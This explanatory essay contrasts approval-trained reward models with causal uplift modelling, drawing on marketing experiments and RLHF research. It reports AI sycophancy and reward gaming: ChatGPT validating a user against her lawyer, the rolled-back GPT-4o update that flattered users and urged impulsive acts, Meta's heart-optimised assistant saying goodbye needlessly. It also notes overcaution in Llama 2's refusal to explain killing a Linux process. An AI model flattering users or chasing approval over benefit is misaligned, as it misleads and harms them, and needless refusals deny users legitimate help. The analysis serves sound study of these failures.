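# Predicted approval and causal benefit in learned reward models

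## Background: training on approval, and what a causal effect is

A reward model predicts which answers people will approve of. Developers of AI assistants fit one to human judgements, then use its scores to train the language model that writes the answers. Approval here means a person's favourable judgement of an answer, given as a rating, a thumbs-up, or a choice of that answer over another. Benefit is how much better the person's situation is because of the answer. People tend to like answers that help them, so approval and benefit often go together, but not always.

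They may have done so for Graciela Dela Torre, who settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon in January 2024 on terms that barred her from bringing it again. According to Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire*, she came to suspect errors in the settlement, and her lawyer told her that she could not reopen the case. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it said yes. In a complaint that The National Law Review quotes, the insurer alleges that the chatbot said the lawyers' messages had "invalidated" her feelings. She dismissed her lawyers, relied on ChatGPT for legal advice and filed a motion that it had drafted. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that a judge refused to revive the case in February 2025.

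Much of this account comes from the insurer, which has sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, and so has an interest in how the story sounds. If the account is right, Dela Torre evidently approved of the answer, since she acted on it, and she ended up with no lawyers and no reopened case. Whether the answer caused that outcome is harder to settle, because she was unhappy with her lawyer before she opened ChatGPT and might have dismissed him anyway.

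### How approval becomes a training signal

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but nobody has a formula for a good backflip, let alone for good advice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. They fitted a model to the choices and used its predictions as the reward. The robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human time.

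Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the recipe to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine machine-written answers to each of many thousands of prompts. Each pair in a ranking counts as one comparison, so ranking nine answers yields 36. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size.

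Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, but the contractors judged the answers and had to guess what each customer wanted. For a while they also marked whether answers were potentially harmful. Ouyang and colleagues dropped that question because it required too much guessing about how people would use the text.

To turn choices into scores, both teams used a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

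P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work in much the same way. The gap between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −log P(chosen beats rejected), which is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. The penalty depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. A score of zero therefore has no fixed meaning, and in particular it does not mean that an answer is no better than giving no answer.

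Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into groups and found that a reward model correctly predicted about 72% of the choices of the contractors whose judgements had trained it, and about 70% of other contractors' choices. Two contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the model predicted a contractor's choices about as well as another contractor would have.

In the last stage the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scores higher. Without some restraint the language model would drift into text unlike anything in the comparisons, where the reward model's scores mean little. Developers therefore put a price on drift:

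maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

Here x is the prompt and y the answer. The reference model is the language model as it stood before this stage, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved away from it. A larger β makes movement more expensive. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem:

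P_tuned(y | x) is proportional to P_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one flattering and one candid, and the reference model gives each half the time. Suppose also that 73% of people prefer the flattering one, which corresponds to a reward lead of one point. With β at 0.5, the ideal tuned model flatters 88% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds in favour of flattery are about 22,000 to 1, so the 27% of people who prefer the candid answer will almost never get it.

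Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution to express an answer's score through the language model's own probabilities: r(x, y) equals β × log(P_tuned / P_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison share that term, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. The developer can therefore fit the language model directly to people's choices. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with most weight on the comparisons the model currently gets most wrong. According to the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), DPO has become a standard alternative to RLHF for models whose weights are public. It is simpler to run, but it learns from the same record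 of which answers people preferred.

### How much still rests on approval in 2026

Developers still rely quite a lot on preference training, though less than in 2022. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, treats it as one part of "post-training", the work that follows a model's initial training on vast amounts of text. Developers also train the model to imitate good answers, and they use reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a maths answer is correct. Checkable rewards are the newest of these methods, and reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing budget.

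Written specifications have also replaced some human rating. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of written principles, and those critiques are used in training. Developers also use language models instead of paid raters to compare answers under a written rubric. An AI judge may be more consistent than a paid rater, and a good rubric can penalise flattery, but the judge still grades the text of an answer without information about what happened to the person who followed it.

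Human feedback continues to play a central role in post-training, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether users like an answer among the things the company's reward signals take into account, along with correctness, safety and agreement with its written specification, but does not give the weights. There is also a market for these judgements. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course that Arena, which tests models by having people compare their answers, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million.

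The share that rests on approval presumably varies by subject. Developers can check code by running tests, but Lambert says they use preferences when there is no right answer. Dela Torre's question about her lawyer is one such case. Sharma and colleagues also found most cause for concern in subjects like these. They flagged about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle as having the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, compared with fewer than 1% of those on software development.

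### Potential outcomes and random assignment

Benefit is a causal notion, and statisticians have a standard notation for causal effects. The treatment might be an assistant's answer to a legal question, and the outcome Y might be the person's savings a year later. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The effect of the treatment on that person is Y(1) − Y(0).

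Nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same person. Dela Torre asked ChatGPT, so what happened next is her Y(1), and we can only guess at her Y(0). Without the chatbot, she might have let the matter drop, found a second lawyer who agreed with the first, or filed a hopeless motion on her own. In that last case, the chatbot's answer did her little harm. Her rating of the answer would not settle this, because it would reflect her reaction to what she read and very little about how her year would have gone if she hadn't asked.

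Researchers therefore usually estimate the average treatment effect, the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) across a population. Marketing analysts, who want this average for each kind of customer, call it uplift. Estimating it doesn't require both outcomes for the same person, only a fair estimate of the mean Y(1) and the mean Y(0). Simply comparing people who chose the treatment with people who did not can give a misleading estimate.

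Take 1,000 imaginary people with a legal dispute, half of them in distress and half calm:

| | People | Number who use an assistant | Disputes that end well without it | Disputes that end well with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 500 | 400 | 30% | 40% |
| Calm | 500 | 100 | 70% | 80% |

The assistant improves everyone's chances by ten percentage points. But 48% of its users see their disputes end well, against 62% of non-users, so the raw comparison makes it look harmful. Distress is a confounder: it affects both who uses the assistant and how they fare. The arithmetic splits neatly:

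raw difference = effect on users + (mean Y(0) of users − mean Y(0) of non-users)

In the example, the effect is +10 and the error is −24, so the observed difference is −14. The error can also make the product look better than it is. If the two usage figures were swapped, so that calm people were the heavy users, the same assistant would appear to help by 34 points.

If a coin flip instead determines who gets the assistant, each group has about half of the distressed people and half of the calm ones. The two groups then have the same mean Y(0), so the second term vanishes and the comparison becomes 60% against 50%, which is the true effect. Random assignment balances distress even if nobody measured it, and also balances confounders nobody thought of, whereas statistical adjustment can only account for what was recorded.

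The guarantee holds on average, so a small trial can still end up with unbalanced groups by chance. The result doesn't show how the treatment affects each individual. An average effect of zero could mean that the treatment does nothing, or that it helps half the people and hurts the other half equally. The simple version also assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome.

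In data from ordinary use, responses are not randomly assigned to users. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and then came back to write things like "I regretted it instantly". In conversations already flagged for concern, signs of actual harm were more common when the user was visibly vulnerable. Claude may lead vulnerable people astray more easily, or more may go wrong in their lives whatever Claude writes. The data fit both explanations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the flagged ones received thumbs-up at an above-average rate. The pattern held across subject areas, so subject alone does not explain it. But users chose whether to leave a rating, and Sharma and colleagues note that they have no ratings for the answers those users might have received instead.

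Even a proper experiment shows an effect only on the outcomes that were recorded. In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal. Before the launch it ran an A/B test, in which users are randomly assigned to different versions, on a small number of users and looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. Within days it was rolling the update back because the model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The test may well have measured the update's effect on approval correctly, but it did not measure how users were faring. OpenAI's first explanation, which Willison (2025) quoted at the time, was that it had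 "focused too much on short-term feedback".

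## Response propensity and uplift in marketing

Direct marketers used randomised control groups long before developers trained chatbots on thumbs-up ratings. They left some customers off a mailing list at random, then compared the two groups' sales to measure how much the mailing had added. But when choosing whom to mail next, most of them dropped the control group from the data and modelled who buys after getting a mailing.

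Marketers call the result a response model. The analyst takes the customers whom an earlier campaign reached, notes which of them bought, and fits a model that predicts a purchase from whatever the company knows about each customer, written x:

response propensity = P(buys | contacted, x)

An uplift model predicts the difference that contact makes:

uplift = P(buys | contacted, x) − P(buys | not contacted, x)

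Uplift is the average treatment effect, calculated separately for each kind of customer. It is harder to learn than response propensity because the training data don't contain any customer's true uplift (Moraes, Proença and colleagues, 2023, *Uplift Modeling*). Each customer's record shows only one outcome, either with the marketing or without it.

The idea goes back at least to 1999, when Nicholas Radcliffe and Patrick Surry presented "Differential response analysis" at a credit-scoring conference. Victor Lo followed in 2002 with "The true lift model". Radcliffe later founded Stochastic Solutions, which sells uplift software. In the company's 2007 white paper, *Generating Incremental Sales*, he objects to the name "response model" because it sounds as if the mailing caused the purchases.

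### Four kinds of customer

Each customer either would or would not buy with the mailing, and either would or would not buy without it. That gives four groups, which now have standard names:

| | Would not buy without contact | Would buy without contact |
|---|---|---|
| **Would buy with contact** | Persuadable | Sure thing |
| **Would not buy with contact** | Lost cause | Sleeping dog |

Only persuadables bring in an extra sale. Mailing a sure thing wastes the postage, and if the letter includes a discount, the company also loses part of the price on a sale it would have made anyway. Retention campaigns seem to reach plenty of sleeping dogs. A subscriber who is likely to leave is often already annoyed, and a call from the company can prompt them to cancel.

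Nobody can sort real customers into this table. Someone who got the letter and bought is either a persuadable or a sure thing, and the sales record is the same in both cases. Analysts have to work with group averages instead.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example with three groups of customers, group S consists mostly of sure things, group P has many persuadables, and group D contains some sleeping dogs.

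| Group | Buys if contacted | Buys if not contacted | Sales per 1,000 contacts | Sales caused per 1,000 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 60% | 58% | 600 | 20 |
| P | 20% | 8% | 200 | 120 |
| D | 30% | 35% | 300 | −50 |

A response model looks only at the first column of percentages and ranks the groups S, D, P. Uplift ranks them P, S, D.

Suppose each group has 1,000 members and the company can afford to contact 1,000 people. With no campaign, it would make 1,010 sales. If it follows the response model, it contacts group S and makes 600 sales to the people it contacted and 1,030 in total. If it contacts group P instead, it makes only 200 sales to the people it contacted but 1,130 in total. If it can afford 2,000 contacts and follows the response model, it also contacts group D, and total sales drop to 980, fewer than with no campaign. Contacting P and S would have brought the total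 to 1,150.

The company could learn all these percentages from a randomised experiment and still not know how many persuadables it has. Group P could be 12% persuadables, 8% sure things and 80% lost causes, with no sleeping dogs. It could also be 20% persuadables, 8% sleeping dogs and 72% lost causes, with no sure things. In both mixes, 20% buy with contact and 8% buy without it. If the company must treat everyone in the group alike, its sales are the same under either mix. The difference might matter a lot to the 8% who would buy without contact, because in the second mix contact stops them from buying.

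Radcliffe describes a North American bank that ran into something like group S. The bank first mailed an offer for an expensive product to about a tenth of its customers, without targeting. About 1.1% of them bought, against 0.9% of the control group. A letter cost some 50 cents and a sale was worth over $1,000, so even that small difference was very profitable. The bank next mailed the 30% of customers whom a response model ranked highest. They bought no more often than similar customers who were not mailed, so the mailing produced no extra sales. A later campaign of about the same size used an uplift model, and Stochastic Solutions puts its extra sales at about three times what random targeting would have produced. The case is more useful as an illustration than as evidence, because Radcliffe altered the figures slightly for confidentiality and sells the uplift method.

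### Retention offers and reminders

Companies that want to keep customers usually rank them by their risk of leaving, or churn risk. Unlike a response model, a churn model predicts what customers will do without the offer, but it also leaves out the effect of contact. Companies hope that contact will have the largest effect on the customers most at risk. Ranking this way would have worked in the example above, since group P had both the lowest sales without contact and the highest uplift.

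Eva Ascarza's "Retention Futility", published in the *Journal of Marketing Research* in 2018, compares targeting the customers at highest risk of leaving with targeting those most sensitive to a retention offer. A prize committee's statement in the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"* describes her two field trials. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to its renewal letters for a random group of members. A mobile phone company in the Middle East texted a random group of customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. Ascarza used the results to estimate how sensitive each kind of customer was to the offer. Targeting the most sensitive customers, rather than those most at risk, lowered churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the customers at highest risk increased churn.

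Neither company ran a second campaign under each rule. Grewal (2019), in *Ascarza’s “Retention Futility”*, reproduces an earlier committee's statement that the comparison came from simulations on the trial data. This is a reasonable method because, among the customers a given rule would have picked, chance determined who got the offer. The difference in outcomes between those who got it and those who didn't therefore estimates what the rule would have achieved. The method assumes that future customers will resemble those in the trial.

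Targeting high-risk customers can reduce churn. In *Target the Ego or Target the Group*, a telecommunications company randomly selected some of its likely churners for a phone call, and the policy cut their churn by 1.9 percentage points from 17.2%. We can't tell from this result alone whether calling other customers would have helped more. Customers also differ in how much they are worth keeping, so *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* ranks them by how much an offer is expected to change profit, after the cost of the offer.

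The same question comes up outside marketing. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyses two trials with over 53,000 community college students in New York. Randomly chosen students got texts and emails reminding them to renew their federal financial aid applications by a June deadline, and the rest got only the college's usual emails. The reminders raised the share who filed on time from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

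Athey and colleagues then asked whom to remind if the college could reach only some of the students. It worked best to start with students who were neither the most nor the least likely to file on their own. Starting with the most likely also did well, but starting with the least likely did very poorly, even though they seem to need the reminder most. In one year of the trial, reminding half of the students under the best rule would have achieved about 75% of the gain from reminding everyone. Presumably a text message can prompt a student who has half decided to file but can do little for one who has left college. The reminders did have smaller effects on students who were no longer enrolled.

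### eBay switches off its search advertising

Online advertising makes it easy to mistake sure things for persuadables. A shop that pays a search engine to show its advertisement alongside certain searches can see how many of the people who clicked went on to buy. But people who search for a product often already intend to buy it, and some would have reached the shop without the advertisement.

Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, switched off eBay's search advertisements to measure how many of the people who clicked on them would have visited the site anyway. They began with advertisements on searches that contained the company's name. eBay stopped paying for these on Yahoo and MSN but kept them on Google for comparison. About 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the ordinary search results, which cost eBay nothing. Someone who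 types "eBay shoes" is already looking for eBay, and the advertisement was just the first link on the page. Blake and colleagues found no measurable short-term benefit from this kind of advertising.

In randomly chosen parts of the United States, eBay stopped advertising on searches that did not mention its name, and it kept the advertisements running elsewhere. The advertisements won some business from new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on clicks by frequent customers, whose purchases the advertisements did not affect. The average return was negative. Across the experiments, the true returns were a fraction of what non-experimental estimates had suggested.

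Search advertising can still be useful to a little-known shop, because few of its customers would have bought from it without seeing an ad. eBay was one of the best-known online shops, so many of the people who clicked its ads would have bought anyway, but it could not have learned this from click data alone.

### When a response model is good enough

Despite these results, there is one good reason to rank customers by how likely they are to buy: estimates of uplift are noisier. Suppose the company in the worked example tests group S on 1,000 people with contact and 1,000 without. Its estimate of how many buy when contacted will typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points, which is small compared with the true rate of 60%. Its estimate of the uplift will typically be off by about 2.2 points, which is more than the true uplift of 2 points. Reducing that error to half a point would require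 about 19,000 people with contact and as many without. In practice, control groups are often small. Stochastic Solutions gives a typical size of about a tenth of the contacted group.

A prediction that is wrong about the size of an effect can still rank people better than a noisy estimate of the effect itself. *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?* (Fernández-Loría, Hou and Loría, 2022) gives an example of two people who have a 20% and a 10% chance of buying without contact, and whose uplifts differ by 3.7 points. If every estimate has a typical error of 3 points, ranking the pair by estimated uplift gets the order wrong 19% of the time, compared with 1% when ranking them by their estimated chance of buying without contact.

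That only helps if the likelier buyers are also the more persuadable ones. In the simplest case, nobody buys the product without the mailing, so the mailing causes every sale and the two models predict the same thing. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also analyse a less extreme case. Suppose people buy once their inclination, plus some luck, crosses a threshold, and contact raises everyone's inclination by the same amount. Contact then matters most for people close to the threshold, whose chance of buying unprompted is somewhat below 50%. Most mailings sell to a small percentage of recipients, so nearly everyone is below that point, where a higher chance of buying goes with a higher uplift. Radcliffe has seen this pattern with some catalogue retailers, perhaps because people who like a catalogue are also more likely to open the new one, but with other catalogues an uplift model did significantly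 better.

The three-group example violates the assumption that contact has the same effect on everyone. Contact multiplies the odds of buying by about 2.9 in group P and 1.1 in group S, and lowers them in group D. When people differ this much, an experiment can be worth its cost, but how large it must be depends on how many people the company plans to reach. In an advertising experiment with 14 million users that Fernández-Loría and colleagues examine, estimated uplift was better for picking the top 1% of users, even when the estimates came from only a few thousand treated people. For picking the top half, it brought no detectable gain even with 8.3 million treated people. The comparison there was demanding, because the alternative ranking already used experimental data to estimate how uplift varied with the chance of buying.

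Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, note that online advertisers rarely use models of causal effects to choose whom to target, even when they judge whole campaigns by A/B tests. That may be sensible in many cases, but a response model's data cannot show which ones, because they include only customers who were targeted. Advertisers need at least a small experiment to find out whether likely buyers are also persuadable.

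### Propensity scores and the customer's interest

Marketers often call a response model a "propensity model", as Stochastic Solutions' *Better Targeting with Uplift Modelling* (2018) does, but statisticians use "propensity score" to mean the probability that a person receives the treatment, given what is known about them. In the second financial aid trial, 90% of students in an early batch and 75% of those in a late batch got reminders, so their propensity scores were 0.9 and 0.75, regardless of how likely they were to file. Athey and colleagues needed these scores to combine the two batches fairly.

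Uplift is the change in whatever outcome the analyst chose to record, which for a company is usually its own sales. Treating uplift as a benefit to the customer is a more serious confusion, because the 120 extra purchases in group P might be useful products or loans that people will regret.

An earlier trial shows how far the two can diverge. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, studied a phone company that encouraged randomly chosen customers to switch to the plans that would cost them least, hoping that happier customers would stay. According to Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone*, the trial covered about 65,000 people, and churn rose from 6% to 10%. For the company, the campaign had reached "sleeping dogs", customers who leave because they are contacted. Those customers may have benefited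 if the advice prompted them to check their bills and find a cheaper provider, but the company's churn figures did not measure this.

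## What a reward model predicts and what it leaves out

Meta has trained a reward model that closely resembles a marketer's response model. Users of Meta AI, the company's assistant, can press on a message and leave a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) labeled a million of the assistant's messages by whether each had received a heart, then fitted a model that predicts the chance of a heart from the conversation and the reply.

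Across ten versions of the assistant, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tried each version on users. Han and colleagues then trained the language model to increase its predicted score, along with its rewards for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the version with no weight on them. It was also more cheerful and sometimes ended conversations for no reason.

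A reward model's score does not show whether users were better off, for three reasons. It may measure the wrong outcome, since a heart rating records approval, and approval may rank replies differently from benefit. It lacks a baseline, since nobody compared the reply with giving no reply. The data may also be confounded, because people choose whether to leave a rating, and the replies they see depend on what they asked.

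Uplift modelling supplies the baseline that a reward model leaves out, which is what would have happened without the answer. When an assistant has to answer, though, this baseline usually doesn't change which answer is best. Most of the harm comes from predicting approval instead of benefit.

### Why the baseline often cancels

A company deciding which customers to mail compares people who differ in how likely they are to buy without a mailing. An assistant usually chooses among many possible answers to one person's question, and what would have happened to that person without an answer is the same whichever one it picks.

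Write V(x, y) for the average outcome of people who ask question x and get answer y, and V(x, none) for their average outcome with no answer. Then:

uplift(x, y) = V(x, y) − V(x, none)

The last term does not contain y, so subtracting it lowers the score of every answer to the question by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. Similarly, if the company had to send each customer one of two letters, the letter that sells more would also have the higher uplift.

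Training responds to the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order, but the gaps don't change either. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the ideal tuned model unchanged. To see why, add c(x) to every reward in the formula for that model:

P_ref(y | x) × exp((r(x, y) + c(x)) / β) = exp(c(x) / β) × P_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

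The factor exp(c(x) / β) is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when we divide by the total to make the probabilities add up to one.

The constant also drops out along the way, at least on average. Policy gradient algorithms, a common way to do this training, sample answers and adjust the model's parameters to make each one more likely in proportion to its reward. Over all possible answers, a constant reward contributes:

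Σ P(y | x) × c(x) × ∇ log P(y | x) = c(x) × ∇ Σ P(y | x) = c(x) × ∇ 1 = 0

Here ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to the parameters. The probabilities sum to one, so a reward that is equal for all answers doesn't change the parameters on average. Developers often subtract a constant from the rewards for each prompt to make the individual steps less noisy.

The argument holds only if the developer cares about average uplift. Suppose one answer helps 30% of people and hurts 25%, while another helps 20% and hurts nobody. The second has the higher average uplift, but a developer who rewarded only the share of people helped would choose the first.

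### A worked example

Suppose many people ask an assistant how to get a deposit back from a landlord. The assistant could confidently tell them to threaten a lawsuit (answer A), or it could give a duller answer that lists which documents to send (answer B).

| | Approve of the answer | Get the deposit back |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 85% | 40% |
| Answer B | 70% | 60% |
| No answer | – | 50% |

Suppose also that 65% of people prefer A when they see both. The approval rates alone don't determine this figure, because many people approve of both answers and still prefer one. The Bradley–Terry formula turns 65% into a reward difference of ln(65/35), or 0.62. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(6.2), which is about 490.

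If the language model gave each answer half the time before training, it now gives A 99.8% of the time. Approval rises from 77.5% to 85%, but the share of people who get their deposit back falls from 50% to 40%. Asking the assistant made no difference on average before training, so people would now do better not to ask it.

A developer who could reward success directly would give A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 0.6. With the same β, training would then multiply the odds of B over A by exp(2), or about 7.4. The assistant would give B 88% of the time, and about 58% of people would get their deposit back. If the developer rewarded uplift instead, the scores would be −0.1 and +0.1. The gap would still be 0.2, and the result would be identical. (The 490 and the 7.4 aren't directly comparable, because one reward is in log-odds and the other in success rates.)

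The baseline can be anything without changing which of the two answers is better:

| Success with no answer | Uplift of A | Uplift of B | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +10 points | +30 points | B |
| 50% | −10 points | +10 points | B |
| 70% | −30 points | −10 points | No answer |

In the last row, though, the assistant should say nothing. Judges could not learn this by comparing A with B, even if they knew how every dispute would end.

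### Scores without a zero point

The last row shows why it matters that Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the answers a rater sees as a treatment and the rater's choice as the outcome, and find that even data free of confounding would not set a zero. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help either. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited comparisons, and do the same for several other data sources.

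Published reward models show how arbitrary score levels can be. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. They had ten leading public reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as a reply. The average score was about −30 for one model and +17 for another, so a score of zero would be far above average for the first and far below average for the second.

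A developer therefore can't tell an assistant to stay silent whenever its best answer scores below zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes the same point about safety filters and systems that route questions to different models. Both need a cut-off, which is meaningless until the raw score has been calibrated on other data. Calibrating it on users' ratings would give the probability that a user approves of the answer, but still wouldn't show how the answer compares with silence.

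Developers could add "no answer" to the options that raters compare. This would give the scores a zero point for approval, but not for benefit. Someone who prefers the threat of a lawsuit to a list of documents will presumably also prefer it to no answer, whether or not it helps them.

### How the wrong outcome gets into the scores

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out the assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry formula. Each answer has a true value. A rater comparing two answers adds a personal bias to each value and picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a particular bell-shaped curve centred on zero, the formula holds exactly. With enough raters, the biases average out, leaving the true values.

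A bias that most raters share becomes part of the score instead of averaging out. If people generally prefer confident prose, confidence raises a response's score. In the deposit example, A's lead of 0.62 could come entirely from merit, or it could combine a 0.40 deficit in merit with a 1.02 advantage in confidence. Both explanations predict that 65% of people choose A, so the comparisons can't distinguish them.

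*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reaches a similar result for raters who don't pay full attention and fall back on defaults, such as a preference for familiar formats or short answers. Bradley–Terry scores can fit such defaults perfectly, and they then rank the worse answer higher whenever the default outweighs the difference in quality that raters noticed. A reward model that predicts people's choices well may therefore just be reproducing their defaults. Full attention wouldn't fully solve the problem, because even a careful reader of answer A doesn't know what the landlord will do.

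Researchers noticed early on that a rising reward might not mean a better assistant. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) calls this problem "objective mismatch", citing reward models that overvalue phrases, such as safety warnings, that don't benefit the user. It also mentions a version of Meta's Llama 2 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the assumption that more reward means better behaviour to fields such as control engineering. Engineers can specify exactly a goal such as minimising a machine's energy use, but nobody can specify a good conversation that precisely.

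Meta's heart reactions are a fairly clear example of a score that measures something narrower than quality. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely leave a heart when the assistant refuses a request. Hearts were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and the reward model gave higher scores to warm, emotional language.

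When Han and colleagues put more weight on hearts, the assistant's average helpfulness score fell, by 4% with a small weight and by 16% with a larger one. That score came from another reward model, trained on paid annotators' comparisons, so the drop shows that the annotators and the people who gave hearts approve of different things. It isn't direct evidence that users benefited less, because neither group's judgements record what happened to the user afterwards.

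Approval, like a marketer's response model, can still be a good enough guide in many cases, because it only has to rank the answers correctly. It probably does this when people can check the answers immediately, as with a spreadsheet formula. It is less reliable for advice about a landlord, where the result comes weeks later.

### Who rates, and which answers they see

Confounding is limited in standard comparison data because collecting the data amounts to running a small randomised experiment. A developer typically samples two answers to a prompt from a language model and shows them to a rater, so chance determines which answers the rater sees for that prompt.

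*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) argues that when researchers randomly assign texts to crowdworkers, differences in their ratings reflect the effect of the text. This no longer holds when readers choose their own texts. For example, people who use hate speech are more likely to read it and to rate it highly, so a model trained on their ratings would overestimate how much other people like it.

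But the effect is on the rating, not on benefit. If people in the deposit example are randomly assigned to see A or B, the gap between 85% and 70% is a sound estimate of how much more approval A causes. The developer still doesn't know the 40% and 60% figures, because nobody asked whether people got their deposits back.

The estimate also applies only to people like the raters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask about niche topics and like the jargon-filled answers they get. The experts' ratings reflect their own preferences accurately, but a reward model trained on them could learn that people with medical questions like jargon, and then score answers to a worried patient on that basis. Developers can avoid this by assigning prompts to raters at random, as they can with paid contractors, but then the raters judge answers meant for someone else.

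Reactions from ordinary users are harder to interpret. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages get a heart. Han and colleagues counted all the rest as negative examples, whether the user disliked the message or just never leaves hearts. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. This is probably because satisfied users end the conversation, the assistant says goodbye, and they leave a heart for the whole conversation. If so, their satisfaction is a confounder, because it leads to both the goodbye and the heart.

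The version of the assistant with the most weight on hearts wrote "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.7%, and in one case kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. It also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Meta assigned users to versions at random, so we can be fairly confident that the training as a whole caused the 28% rise in hearts. We can't tell whether the goodbyes contributed to the rise or were just a pattern the model learned from confounded data. Statistical methods can correct for some of this confounding, but hearts still wouldn't measure benefit.

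### Where the baseline does matter

The baseline cancels only if the assistant has to answer and the developer compares answers to the same question. Neither is always true.

An assistant that acts without being asked can always do nothing instead. GitHub Copilot, for example, suggests code when a programmer pauses, and reading the suggestion takes time even if the programmer rejects it. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) defines a suggestion's value as its uplift in seconds, which is the time the programmer would need without it minus the time needed with it, including any wait.

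Suppose a programmer using Copilot needs 5 seconds to read a suggestion, and then either 10 seconds to tidy it up after accepting it or 30 seconds to write the code by hand. Accepting it saves 20 seconds, so showing it is worth the 5 seconds of reading only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. If writing the code by hand took just 15 seconds, showing the suggestion would save no time even if the programmer were certain to accept it. Whether Copilot should show a suggestion therefore depends on how much time accepting it would save, as well as on the chance of acceptance.

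Mozannar and colleagues could not estimate these times well from usage records, so they used the predicted chance of acceptance instead. They tested this on records of 535 programmers, who had accepted about a fifth of the suggestions they saw. The approach could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, and the programmers had rejected about 95% of those. This looks like a sensible way to cut interruptions, although a programmer may reject a suggestion and still get a useful idea from it.

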